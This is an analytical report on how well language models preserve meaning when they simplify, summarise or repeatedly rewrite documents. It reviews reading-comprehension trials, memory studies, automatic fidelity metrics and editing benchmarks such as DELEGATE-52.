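At an error rate of 1.2% per claim, and if errors are independent, a letter with ten claims has an 11% chance of containing at least one error, and a report with 50 claims has a 45% chance. To keep 95% of its 50-claim reports free of errors, a company would need an error rate of at most about 0.1% per claim. The memo study doesn't establish whether simplification comes close to that, since the rate for rewriting a single text may be much lower.

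### Four patterns of error

Luo and colleagues also asked an investment professional to read some of the memos closely against the filings. The reader, who didn't look at any by Qwen, found four recurring patterns:

- **Time:** the memo describes something that happened outside the reporting period, sometimes presenting a later event as an established fact.
- **Unit:** the figure exists in the filings, but the memo gets its size or direction wrong, for example by turning a fall into a rise.
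- **Context:** the model uses the right document but the wrong place in it, for example by swapping two neighbouring rows in a table of forecasts.
- **Concept:** the memo treats two different measures as one, such as operating cash flow and free cash flow, which is what remains after investment in things like buildings and equipment.

No counts are available for these patterns, which can overlap. The unit, context and concept errors are distortions that could also happen when a model simplifies a single report. Concept errors are perhaps the most likely, because "cash flow" is the obvious plain wording for both measures. Context errors also appeared in ordinary office work, where the two finance experts in *Comparing Open-Source and Commercial LLMs for Domain-Specific Analysis and Reporting* found figures attributed to the wrong region.

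Time errors are closer to hallucinations, and they are the hardest for this method to count. If a memo on the first quarter mentions a merger that the company announced in the third, nothing in the first-quarter filings contradicts it, so the software tends to label the claim "unverified". That label doesn't count as an error, even if the memo's whole outlook depends on the merger.

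## Reading tests of simplified text

A reading test can show what a text's intended readers take from it, while specialists and official filings can show only whether the text is accurate. Researchers write questions from the source text, give some people the source and others the simplified version, and compare the scores. If the second group does as well as the first, the simplified version has conveyed the information that the questions cover.

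When scores drop, either the simplified text omits or misstates information, or readers can't follow its wording. Testing strong readers largely rules out the wording as the cause. Testing people who struggle with the source text shows whether simplification helps them, but the benefit of easier wording can hide lost content.

### Questions that readers couldn't answer

In *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) tested the comprehension of 112 good readers, all native English speakers. The texts were 60 paragraphs of general news from *The Guardian*, with three multiple-choice questions each. Each participant read the originals, simplifications by human editors, or the output of one of nine automatic systems. The systems were ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and eight specialised simplification programs.

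Each question had one right answer and three wrong ones. Agrawal and Carpuat added a fifth option, "unanswerable", for cases where the passage didn't support the question or any of the answers. Without it, readers who couldn't find an answer in the passage would have to guess, and would sometimes guess right. The table shows the results for five of the eleven versions, with wrong and "unanswerable" responses calculated from the published scores.

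| Version | Correct | Wrong | Marked unanswerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 78% | 9% | 12% |
| Human editors | 77% | 8% | 14% |
| MUSS (best automatic system) | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Keep it Simple (worst automatic system) | 21% | 15% | 64% |

Agrawal and Carpuat stress that readers marked at least 14% of the questions unanswerable even with the best system. But readers of the original, which contained all the answers, marked 12% unanswerable. Those questions required complicated inferences, and the option to mark a question unanswerable seems to have made readers cautious. Out of 180 questions, readers marked 22 unanswerable from the original, 26 from the editors' version and 27 from ChatGPT's, so by this measure ChatGPT omitted hardly more than the editors did.

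The results are a little worse when limited to questions that readers could answer from both human-written versions. Readers marked 8% of these unanswerable with the best system and 47% with the worst. Even the 8% probably overestimates the lost content, because only one person answered each question for each version, and a second reader might have disagreed. When Agrawal and Carpuat had a second group answer some of the questions, agreement was only moderate (0.44, where 1 is perfect).

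They suspect that the systems deleted too much. Keep it Simple clearly did, cutting the average paragraph from 137 words to 74. The evidence is weaker for the other systems. Checking how many words from the answer options remained in the passage flagged 68% of the unanswerable questions, but also 41% of the answerable ones. The systems also failed on different questions, and no question was answered correctly by the readers of all nine. A company therefore can't assume that a new model will omit the same things as the old one.

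### Google's randomised trial

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test of whether simplification helps people who don't know the subject. The researchers, all at Google, recruited 4,563 adults for a study of 31 short texts in six subject areas, and excluded anyone with a background in the area they would read about. (Their tables add up to 4,813 participants, perhaps because some people took part in more than one area.) A few of the texts resemble what businesses send out, such as a clause from a rental contract, a property disclosure form and official guidance on tax deductions.

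Guidroz and colleagues randomly assigned people to read the original, a simplified version or both. Half of the groups could look at the text while answering and half couldn't. For each text, the researchers wrote two questions with five possible answers each. They worked from the original without seeing the simplified version, so they couldn't favour points the model had handled well. The simplifier ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, with a prompt that other models had refined to avoid losing or adding information.

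When people could look at the text while answering, those who read the original got 44.3% of the questions right, and those who read the simplified version got 48.2% right. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 1.6 to 6.3 percentage points.

| Subject | Gain from simplified text (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Biomedical research | 14.6 |
| Finance | 5.5 |
| Aerospace and computer science | 3.8 |
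| Law | 3.5 |
| All six subjects | 3.9 |

Guidroz and colleagues call the gains in finance and law significant, which is surprising for law. The biomedical texts had the same number of questions as the legal texts and about as many participants, and their gain had a margin of error of about 6 points. With a similar margin, the true effect for law could be anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 9. The finance result is somewhat firmer because finance had a few more questions.

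The table omits two subjects, biology and literature/philosophy. Three of the four listed gains are close to or above the overall gain, and the biomedical gain is far above it. If each group had a similar mix of subjects, people must have done about 2 points worse on average with the simplified texts in the two omitted subjects. A loss that small may be due to chance.

Confidence rose in both of those subjects anyway. Across the whole trial, people who read simplified texts rated their confidence in their answers 0.24 points higher on a scale from −2 to 2, and the task 0.33 points easier. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor stand-in for comprehension. This matters for companies that judge a letter by how many customers phone about it. The firm in the FCA's review that received fewer helpline calls may well have made its sales process clearer, but calls could also fall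 because more customers misunderstood the process without realising it.

People who couldn't look back at the text scored up to about 9 points lower, whichever version they read. The advantage of the simplified version stayed at about 4 points. That is encouraging for letters, which people often read once and put away, although here people answered the questions straight after reading.

The scores are low, considering that guessing alone would yield 20%. Participants were paid survey-takers with no personal reason to care about the texts, and some probably hurried. Guidroz and colleagues think this lowered scores in all groups. It could also have changed the size of the gain from simplification, since someone with a real tax bill might work through a difficult original that a survey-taker would skim.

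### How a score can rise while an exception disappears

Readers did worse on some questions after simplification, and Guidroz and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was chance or distorted information. An average score can hide such losses. Suppose a company tests the refund notice with four questions, about the thirty-day period, its start date, the two-hundred-pound cap and the exception for personalised items. The scores below are invented.

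| Question | Source text | Simplified text without the exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many days? | 60% | 80% |
| Counted from when? | 60% | 80% |
| What is the most you can get back? | 60% | 80% |
| Can you return an engraved watch? | 60% | 10% |
| Average | 60% | 62.5% |

A simplified text can raise the average score on a reading test even though nine in ten readers now wrongly expect a refund. If the test has no question about the refund, the text in this example scores 80% and appears successful.

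Agrawal and Carpuat's fifth option would probably not help, because it catches a missing fact only when the reader notices a gap. Without the exception, the general rule appears to cover the watch, so most people would confidently answer yes. The loss would show up only as a wrong answer, and only if somebody had written the question.

If a text contains n facts and researchers pick q of them at random to ask about, the chance that no question covers a particular fact is 1 − q/n. With two questions on a text of ten facts, that chance is 80%. Exceptions are probably missed more often, since question writers tend to ask about the main point. Several of Guidroz and colleagues' questions focus on the main point, such as one about the main idea of modern portfolio theory.

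Their published texts contain errors that the questions didn't detect. Under the tax guidance, anyone who was a "nonresident alien" during the year can't take the standard deduction, a fixed amount that reduces taxable income. Gemini explained the term as "someone not a US citizen living in the US", but US tax law uses it for foreigners who don't count as residents. A green-card holder living in Ohio could conclude from the simplified version that she can't take the deduction, when she normally can, and might pay too much tax. She could still have answered both test questions correctly, because they were about why someone might itemise deductions and what might limit the standard deduction.

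The biomedical texts, where simplification helped most, have a similar problem. One source gives a 9% response rate in solid tumours for CAR T-cell therapy, a treatment that uses the patient's own immune cells. In the rewrite, 9% looks like the therapy's overall success rate. Neither question covered this. In a legal text, "substantive rights" became "important rights", which loses the contrast with procedure that the sentence depends on.

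Reading tests can miss changes in meaning, even in the example that Agrawal and Carpuat use to explain their method. In the original paragraph, a roboticist warns that an "off-the-shelf" drone will crash if it loses radio contact. In the simplified version, he is quoted as saying that any drone will. The test question is what happens to a typical drone, so readers of both versions would choose the same correct answer. Agrawal and Carpuat acknowledge that their questions don't measure completeness. In 70% of their passages, the questions drew on at least 60% of the text, which is good coverage for a reading test but can still leave a large part of a paragraph unchecked.

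The questions can also be faulty. One text in Google's trial is a warning that a pool barrier may not meet safety standards. The answer marked correct for why the pool might be unsafe is that the barrier "might automatically close", which the text doesn't support. Readers who picked it probably did so by ruling out less plausible options.

Factual questions also don't detect a slant. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared how well people recalled facts after reading AI-generated or human-written accounts of historical events. Readers of the AI summaries scored higher than readers of expert blog posts or Wikipedia articles, even when the summaries were politically biased.

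A company can avoid part of the problem by writing a question for every condition, exception, deadline and amount in a letter, and checking each question's score separately. This is feasible for a standard letter sent to a hundred thousand customers, but impractical for letters that a model writes individually.

### What readers decide and remember

A more direct test is to ask people what they would do after reading. In an experiment described in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, people who read chatbots' summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for people who read the original reviews. The experiment tested summaries of consumer reviews, so the size of the effect won't carry over to a plainer version of a contract. But the difference of about 32 percentage points is more than twice the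 largest gain in comprehension for any subject in Google's trial. The result also fits Lee and colleagues' finding that summaries changed models' verdicts on shares.

Readers who have also seen the original, such as people who get the minutes of a meeting they attended, might spot mistakes. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested this with a video rather than business text. Participants watched a short animation of a car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian. The junction had a stop sign in one version and a yield (give way) sign in the other. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary and then answered questions about what they had seen.

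Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% remembered the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a summary with the wrong sign. Guessing between the two choices would have given 50%. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that it made no difference whether the researchers attributed the summary to an AI or to a person. Being familiar with AI or distrusting it didn't help participants either.

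The gap between the two groups probably overstates the damage, because an accurate summary may have reminded some people of a sign they had forgotten. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the false detail also came from the researchers rather than the model. They edited AI-generated summaries so that people who had seen one sign read about the other. The experiment updates one from the 1970s, in which Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of an accident and misled them about the same two signs. So the effect isn't peculiar to AI, though AI changes how many summaries people read and who checks them.

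Sim, Eiger and Kohno also looked at the mistakes models make without being asked to. They had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write 20 factual summaries of the two clips. Nineteen left out the main event, the car hitting the pedestrian. Summarising a video is a different task from rewriting a text, and 20 summaries of two nearly identical clips can't establish an error rate.

Another experiment used written articles, which are closer to office reading. Participants read an article and then either read an AI-generated summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. For some participants, the AI mixed false points in with the true ones. They remembered less of the article's actual content and were less confident about the true points they recalled, one of the researchers said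 in Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie it can make you believe it*. If the same holds for business documents, an employee who has read a contract can't be relied on to notice that a later plain version has changed a condition without rereading the contract.

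## Automatic measures of omission, error and hallucination

Reading tests and specialist panels take weeks, so a company that rewrites thousands of letters can't run one for each. Software can compare every new version with its source in seconds. The available measures work in quite different ways, which are easiest to compare on one short rule, modelled on the deadline that ChatGPT reversed in the Dutch maternity letter:

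> Source: apply no earlier than 4 weeks before leave
>
> New version: apply no later than 4 weeks before leave

The two sentences share seven of their eight words. Someone who applies three weeks before leave complies with only the first, and someone who applies six weeks before leave complies with only the second.

### Overlap with a human simplification

SARI, the word-matching score from the Amsterdam tests, is the usual measure in simplification research. It needs three texts: the source, the new version and a reference, which is a simplification written by a person. For each operation (adding, keeping and deleting words), precision (P) is the share of the new version's choices that the person also made, and recall (R) is the share of the person's choices that the new version also made. Two formulas combine them:

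F = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

SARI = 100 × (F for adding + F for keeping + F for deleting) ÷ 3

Suppose an editor simplified the rule to "apply in the 4 weeks before leave". The editor kept five words of the source, deleted "no", "earlier" and "than", and added "in" and "the". The reversed version kept seven words, including the editor's five, so its precision for keeping is 5/7, its recall is 1 and F is 0.83. It deleted only "earlier", one of the editor's three deletions, so precision for deleting is 1, recall is 1/3 and F is 0.50. It added only "later", which the editor didn't add, so F for adding is 0.

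| Version | Keeping | Deleting | Adding | SARI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| apply no later than 4 weeks before leave (wrong) | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0 | 44 |
| apply no sooner than 4 weeks before leave (right) | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0 | 44 |
| The source, unchanged (right) | 0.77 | 0 | 0 | 26 |

The wrong rule scores the same as a correct paraphrase and much better than the untouched source. The full measure also counts short sequences of words, but that doesn't help here because neither "later" nor "sooner" occurs in the reference.

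SARI is also weak at detecting lost content. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* reports one company's results in a contest for simplifying medical abstracts. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the abstracts sentence by sentence to 73% of their original length and scored 47.4 on SARI. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote whole abstracts to 28% of their length and still scored 44.0, though the company considers these versions too short to preserve the facts. The models and references differed, so the comparison is imprecise, but a measure of lost content should have put the two scores much further apart.

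Added content has little effect on SARI. *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2* (Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) compares one team's simplifications with and without an extra step for removing unsupported statements. On 37 abstracts, the step cut the share of added words from 31% to 23%, and SARI rose by one point. On a larger set of 217, the share fell from 24% to 19%, and SARI dropped by one point.

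D-SARI, a version of SARI for whole documents, lowers the same three component scores when an output is the wrong length, then averages them. Vehomäki and Kaski used it on their notices about software flaws. The small model Gemma 3 got the best score (0.14, against 0.09 for GPT-4o), although it was the model that reduced most notices to a single sentence.

### Word and sentence vectors

Language models can represent a word as a vector, a long list of numbers computed from the word and its neighbours. Words that occur in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between them is close to 1. BERTScore matches each word of one text with the most similar word of the other and averages the cosines:

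P = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

R = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here x₁ to xₘ are the vectors for the new version and y₁ to yₙ are those for the source. Precision falls when the new version contains something unlike anything in the source, and recall falls when part of the source has no counterpart in the new version. The final score combines them with the same F formula as SARI.

In the example, seven of the eight words match exactly. "Earlier" and "later" are opposites, but they appear in similar contexts, so their vectors will be fairly similar. If their cosine is 0.8 (an invented figure), precision and recall are both (7 + 0.8) ÷ 8, or 0.975. Even a cosine of 0 would give 0.875. In a 200-word letter, the same reversal with a cosine of 0.8 would lower a perfect score to 0.999. The editor's correct version would score lower than the wrong one, because "in" and "the" have no close matches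 in the source.

The study of software-flaw notices measured sentence similarity, which turns each text into a single vector and takes the cosine of the two. This measure also has trouble with opposites, and it can't distinguish an omission from an addition because the score is the same whichever text comes first. GPT-4o's first versions of the notices averaged 0.90, although the specialists passed only five of the 40.

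BERTScore is also limited by text length. The model it commonly uses accepts at most 512 tokens, about a page, and software may cut off the rest. An error on page three of a report would then not affect the score.

The absolute scores also mean little. BERTScore averaged 0.58 for GPT-4o's notices and about 0.9 for the output of much weaker models in the contest described below. The two studies probably computed BERTScore with different underlying models or scales. A company that adopts a threshold such as "at least 0.85" from another study may therefore accept or reject every text.

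### A score trained on human judgments

MeaningBERT (Beauchemin et al., 2023) is a language model trained to predict how similar in meaning people would consider two sentences. It could in principle learn that swapping "earlier" for "later" matters more than swapping it for "sooner", but only if its training examples include enough pairs like the first with low ratings. It outputs a single number, which doesn't show what changed.

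The organisers of a 2025 contest at the TSAR workshop on text simplification chose MeaningBERT to measure whether entries kept the meaning of the source. Entrants had to rewrite 100 texts at levels A2 and B1. *HULAT-UC3M at TSAR 2025 Shared Task* (Sanchez-Gomez, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) describes a Madrid team's entry, which ranked 14th of 20. The team tested two models on 20 practice texts, each with a long and a short prompt. One was Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and the other was Ettin, which has one-twentieth as many parameters. The last column of the table shows AlignScore, a measure of whether one text supports another, which the team added.

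| Model and prompt | MeaningBERT | BERTScore | AlignScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, long | 0.653 | 0.884 | 0.560 |
| Llama 3 8B, short | 0.717 | 0.900 | 0.604 |
| Ettin, long | 0.690 | 0.903 | 0.430 |
| Ettin, short | 0.818 | 0.881 | 0.558 |

Ettin got the highest MeaningBERT score with the short prompt and, narrowly, the highest BERTScore with the long one. But when the team read its output, they found frequent hallucinations and repetitions. Ettin had turned a text about NASA tracking asteroids into one about a new space telescope, and a text on business etiquette into a list of generic points with no link to the source. The team decided not to enter the model.

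Sanchez-Gomez and colleagues don't explain the high scores. One likely reason is that Ettin often returned difficult texts almost unchanged. A copy keeps the meaning perfectly, so enough near-copies can keep the average high despite a few invented details. MeaningBERT's average would then be a poor guide even if each score were reasonable.

AlignScore did somewhat better. It clearly ranked Ettin's long-prompt output last, but gave Ettin's short-prompt output practically the same score as Llama's long-prompt output (0.558 and 0.560); the team found the problem by reading the outputs.

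In another of their examples of hallucination, Ettin added to a text about *Life of Pi* that the boy is a vegetarian who must feed the tiger. The team calls this inaccurate, but it fits the novel, so a check against general knowledge would not catch it.

### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model takes two texts, called the premise and the hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Its advantage over similarity measures is that the order of the texts matters, so it can make the two-way comparison described for the refund notice. Using the source as the premise can reveal additions and changes, and using the new version as the premise can reveal omissions.

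The reversed rule should fail the entailment test in both directions, since applying three weeks before leave satisfies one version but not the other. The two rules don't strictly contradict each other, though, because applying exactly four weeks before leave satisfies both. A checker that flags only contradictions could therefore miss the error. One that flags any lack of entailment would catch it, if the model handles "earlier" and "later" correctly.

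The stricter setting produces false alarms. It may reject a helpful explanation of "personalised" in the refund notice, and when it checks whether the new version entails the source, it flags every deletion, even a harmless one. Someone therefore has to decide which source sentences the new version must entail.

Long documents are also a problem because entailment models accept only short inputs. Marturi and Elwazzan (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches*, cut each source into overlapping 100-word passages and kept the highest entailment probability from any passage. With this method, if a contract says that customers get refunds but gives the exception for personalised items a page later, "Customers get refunds" would pass because the first passage alone supports it.

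### Questions and claims

Another approach automates the reading test. One model writes questions about the simplified text, a second model answers them from both the source and the simplified text, and software compares the answers. Different answers suggest a hallucination or a distortion. Writing the questions from the source should reveal omissions, because the simplified text won't contain the answers when content is missing.

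Detecting the reversed rule depends on which question is asked. "How many weeks before leave does the rule mention?" has the answer "4" in both texts, but "What is the earliest time to apply?" has the answer "4 weeks before leave" in the source and no answer in the new version. Tests with human readers have the same weakness.

Claim checking divides the new version into single statements and looks for support for each one in the source:

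Share supported = supported claims ÷ all claims in the new version

Share retained = source claims the reader needs that the new version supports ÷ all source claims the reader needs

Hallucinations and distortions lower the share of claims in the simplified text that the source supports, while omissions and distortions lower the share of source claims that the simplified text preserves. In a letter with 20 claims, a reversed deadline would lower the share supported to 95%, which sounds harmless, but the software can at least identify the unsupported claim. Luo and colleagues used the first half of this method on investment memos.

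Dividing a text into claims can change its meaning. "We will refund your deposit if you return the equipment" might become "We will refund your deposit" and "You return the equipment". A new version that dropped the "if" would then support both claims. A program may also count the reversed rule as partly confirmed because it finds "4 weeks before leave" in the source, as happened with the impossible sales figure in the Home Depot memo.

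### Tests against errors that people marked

Vendeville and colleagues tested six existing measures on their 2,659 simplified scientific sentences, which people had labelled for errors. They reported each measure's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen faulty sentence as more likely to be faulty than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

FactCC, which is related to the entailment models but was trained on summaries with artificially added errors, reached 0.68. Two question-answering measures, FEQA and QAGS, got 0.52 and 0.51, no better than guessing. FactAcc, which compares extracted subject-relation-object triples, got 0.44, and LENS, which was trained on human ratings of simplifications, got 0.37.

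BERTScore's result of 0.23 is as far from 0.5 as 0.77 is, and so equally informative but in the opposite direction, although the paper interprets it as a sign of limited ability. BERTScore may have given faulty sentences higher marks than sound ones, or the researchers may have treated high similarity as a sign of error rather than soundness. In the second case, BERTScore would have been the best of the six at separating faulty sentences from sound ones.

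The results by type of error are clearer. The next table shows the area under the precision-recall curve. On this measure, random guessing scores about the same as the share of sentences that contain the error.

| Type of error | Guessing | Best measure | Its score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of informative content | 0.20 | LENS | 0.23 |
| Out-of-scope generation | 0.16 | FactCC | 0.25 |
| Contradiction of the source | 0.14 | FactCC | 0.17 |
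| Overgeneralisation | 0.12 | LENS | 0.19 |

Additions were the easiest to detect, but even for these the best measure was far from reliable. For omissions, the most common error, no measure did much better than guessing. The labels may be partly to blame, because the annotators hardly agreed with one another on information errors, and no software can match partly arbitrary labels. The measures are also older and were mostly built for summaries, but people still use several of them to report that a model "preserves meaning".

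### The SimpleText contests

The organisers of SimpleText, the contest for which those sentences were written, have since asked teams to build better detectors. In 17 of the 36 sets of simplifications that teams submitted in 2024, at least a tenth of the source sentences led to whole sentences with no basis in the source. In seven sets, at least half did. One system that simplified an abstract about enlarging images added that the methods were designed to help people with mental health problems.

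In the 2025 round, teams had to label sentences as "spurious" or not, with access to the source in one version of the task and without it in the other. The figures don't support the claim in the organisers' overview that systems detected spurious content with high accuracy even without the source. Such a result would be surprising, since nobody can tell that a deadline is wrong without knowing the right one.

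About 90% of the test sentences had the label "spurious", so a program that gives every sentence that label has an accuracy of 0.90 and an F score of 0.95 (0.90 precision, perfect recall). The table compares these scores with some of the results.

| Method | Source available | Accuracy | F score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label everything spurious | No | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Top-ranked entry without the source | No | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
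| Entailment model alone | Yes | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Language-model judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | Yes | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Best trained classifier | Yes | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The top-ranked entry that did not use the source hardly beat the program that labels everything. With the source, the best classifier was nearly perfect, but this result is less impressive than it seems because an automatic rule, not a person, assigned the labels. The rule counted a sentence as spurious if more than 10% of its words had no counterpart in the source.

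By that rule, assuming that a new word has no counterpart, "apply no later than 4 weeks before leave" is spurious because one word in eight is new. The correct version, with "sooner", is spurious for the same reason. If the sentence had 12 words, one new word would be only 8% and neither version would count. The rule mostly detects rewording, which is what simplification consists of, and this explains how 90% of the sentences could fail. People who labelled sentences from the same contest found out-of-scope content in only 16%. The near-perfect classifier had learned to imitate a word-matching rule, so this test doesn't show how well it would find a real hallucination.

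The poor result for entailment is therefore hard to interpret too. Marturi and Elwazzan found that the entailment model flagged only 31% of the spurious sentences. It may have missed real errors, or it may have correctly accepted paraphrases. They also combined entailment, similarity, a judge and a trained classifier in a small neural network, which did about as well as the classifier alone, even though the classifier had no access to the source.

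In a second task in 2025, systems had to identify which kinds of error a sentence contained. This task used human-assigned labels, and the scores were much lower. The best system, a trained classifier combined with a language model, got an F score of 0.76 for recognising sentences without errors, but only 0.30 for information errors and 0.37 for simplification errors. The organisers suggest using such systems to filter out error-free sentences so that people can concentrate on the rest. If precision and recall were about equal, roughly a quarter of the sentences that passed this filter would still contain an error.

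The 2026 round, which used medical abstracts, is more informative because its main score, macro F, averages the F scores for faulty and sound texts. Labelling everything as faulty no longer scores well, and would have scored about 0.47 on the 2025 data. According to *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track*, the best team scored 0.82 for whole documents, and Writerslogic scored 0.81 with an entailment model it had fine-tuned on 350,000 pairs of sources and sentences.

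Two details suggest caution about using such a detector on letters. The company's model scored 0.92 on the development data but 11 points lower on new texts of the same kind, and business letters differ much more from the development data. The five types of error also do not include omissions, only leaked instructions, ungrounded additions, failed output, repetition and unnecessary additions that the source does support. In the company's simpler detector, the most useful signals were the share of words that don't occur in the source, the overlap between the two texts and the position of the sentence in the document, which matters because a model that has departed from the source tends to keep doing so. Changing a single word to its opposite in the middle of a letter would barely affect any of these signals.

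### Language-model judges

A language-model judge gets both texts and an instruction, for example to rate from 0 to 100 how well the meanings match or to list every discrepancy. It needs no reference or training data, and it can take the whole document into account. A current model that is given only the two versions of the application rule and asked whether they mean the same will very probably detect the reversal. Detecting it is harder when the document is long and the model has to give a single score.

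*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a Microsoft Research study of repeated editing, measured how much of a document survived after a model had changed it and then tried to restore it. For each of 52 kinds of document, including accounting ledgers, recipes and program code, the researchers wrote software that converts texts into structured data and compares the data.

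A recipe, for instance, becomes a list of ingredients with quantities and units, a list of steps and a list of tips. The ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect. Similarity measures tend to penalise the change to 0.2 kg more, because "0.2 kg" looks less like "200 g" than "800 g" does.

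They then checked whether general-purpose measures could replace this software. They calculated the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between each general measure and the purpose-built one on 9,851 pairs of original and restored documents, spread evenly over the range of scores. The square of ρ is the share of the variation in one ranking that the other explains.

GPT 5.4, used as a judge, had the highest correlation (ρ = 0.634), which explains about 40% of the variation. But in many of these pairs, one text was much shorter than the other, which any measure can detect. Among the roughly 4,600 pairs of similar length, the judge's correlation fell to 0.474, or about 22% of the variation. Simple measures of shared characters and words reached about 0.40 (16%), and BERTScore 0.284 (8%). The claim in the paper's main text that general measures capture at most 25% of the variation therefore holds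 only for the pairs of similar length. Those are the relevant pairs for simplification, though, since a rewritten letter is usually about as long as its source.

The measures that count shared characters or words scored harmless rewording too low. The judges and the measures based on vectors gave high scores to documents that looked like the original but contained serious errors, which is the more dangerous fault for a company.

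The purpose-built scores also depend on human choices, such as counting tips half as much as steps, so a judge's different score may be reasonable. Few of the documents were ordinary prose, and the task was to restore a text exactly, not to simplify it. Judging a simplification is harder, because the judge has to accept new wording while rejecting new meaning. A newer model may judge better. Judges may also be better suited to narrow questions about short texts, such as the comparisons of certainty in the study by Belem and colleagues, than to scoring a whole document.

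Laban and colleagues consider the judge too expensive for their purpose, at $4 to $5 per 1,000 comparisons. A company would pay about half a cent per document, so cost is no reason to avoid it.

Companies whose documents follow a pattern can also use the purpose-built approach. Software could turn every maternity letter into a table with fields for the earliest and latest application dates, the agency that pays, and the events to report. In the example, the date would appear as the earliest in the source's table but as the latest in the new version's, so comparing the tables would expose the reversal. The result depends on the choice of fields and on the step that fills them, which may itself need a language model. If the table has no field for the rule on illness in the last weeks before the leave, the software won't detect that the rule is missing.

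## What happens when a document is rewritten many times

Companies often rewrite the same text several times. A bank might have a model simplify its account terms, shorten them for an app and update them a year later, each time starting from the latest version. Laban and colleagues built DELEGATE-52, the 52-field benchmark they used in their test of automatic judges, to measure how much of a document is preserved after repeated rewriting.

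### Edits and their opposites

Checking a long chain of edits would normally require someone to write a correct version of the document for every step. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using only reversible edits. One instruction might ask the model to split a ledger into a file for each expense category, and the next might ask it to merge the files back into one ledger. A perfect model would return the original. Software then compares the result with the original using the purpose-built scores, where 100 means that nothing of substance has changed.

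Some edits necessarily lose information. For example, rearranging the sections of a report loses their original order, so the instruction also told the model to save that order in a separate file.

A round trip is an edit followed by its opposite, and each run had ten round trips, or 20 interactions. The researchers wrote five to ten pairs of edits for most documents and reused them when they ran out. The documents had 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and came with related files that the model didn't need. The model carried out each instruction in a new session, with no memory of the earlier ones and no hint that the next instruction would undo its work.

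A model that left the document unchanged would score 100. To check for this, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 steps. The models being tested had attempted at least part of the edit in 94% of steps, but only part of it in 17%. A partial edit is easier to undo, so the scores are probably slightly too high.

### How much the models lost

After 20 interactions, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4) had lost an average of 25% of the documents' content, and the average for all 19 models was 50%. Gemini did best, with a score of 80.9. These percentages are points on the purpose-built scores, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

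The models were improving fast. GPT-4o, which wrote the plain versions of the software-flaw notices, scored 14.7, while GPT 5.4, released 16 months after the version of GPT-4o in this test, scored 71.5. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with models released since the paper came out in April 2026, and the newest ones would very likely do better. Other tests of document editing suggest that long tasks are still harder than short ones. In *DocOps* (2026), a set of 210 editing tasks, performance fell substantially as tasks required models to keep track of more steps and preserve more of a file's structure. *WordEval* (2026), a benchmark for editing Word files, warns that high scores on controlled tasks don't imply safe behaviour in long workflows.

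Losses also varied with the type of document. Strong models lost less than 1% of Python code on average, but did worse on natural-language documents such as earnings statements, recipes and fiction. In single round trips by GPT 5.2, science and engineering documents scored 97.3 on average, and everyday documents such as calendars scored 89.9. Documents lost less when they were repetitive or had many numbers, and more when they read like ordinary prose. These effects were modest (about a quarter of a standard deviation for prose), but they suggest that the tables in an earnings statement may survive better than the commentary around them.

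Longer documents lost more. Laban and colleagues cut five list-like documents, such as a ledger and a calendar, to different lengths and had GPT 5.4 edit each version. After 20 interactions, versions of about 1,000 tokens scored 91.4 and those of about 10,000 scored 59.9. Removing the unneeded files raised GPT 5.4's score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8.

Four GPT models scored lower when they had tools to open files, write files and run Python code than when they had none. The drop was 3 points for GPT 5.4 and 9 for GPT 4.1. The tools should have let the models change one part of a document without touching the rest. The models also saw only the names of the unneeded files and could leave them closed. One likely reason for the lower scores is that GPT 5.4 wrote out whole files itself in roughly half its sessions, which risks altering details as much as any other rewrite does.

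### Few errors, but severe ones

Most of the loss came from sudden failures rather than the gradual decline that the averages suggest. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points. Such failures accounted for 86% of Gemini's total loss and 81% of GPT 5.4's.

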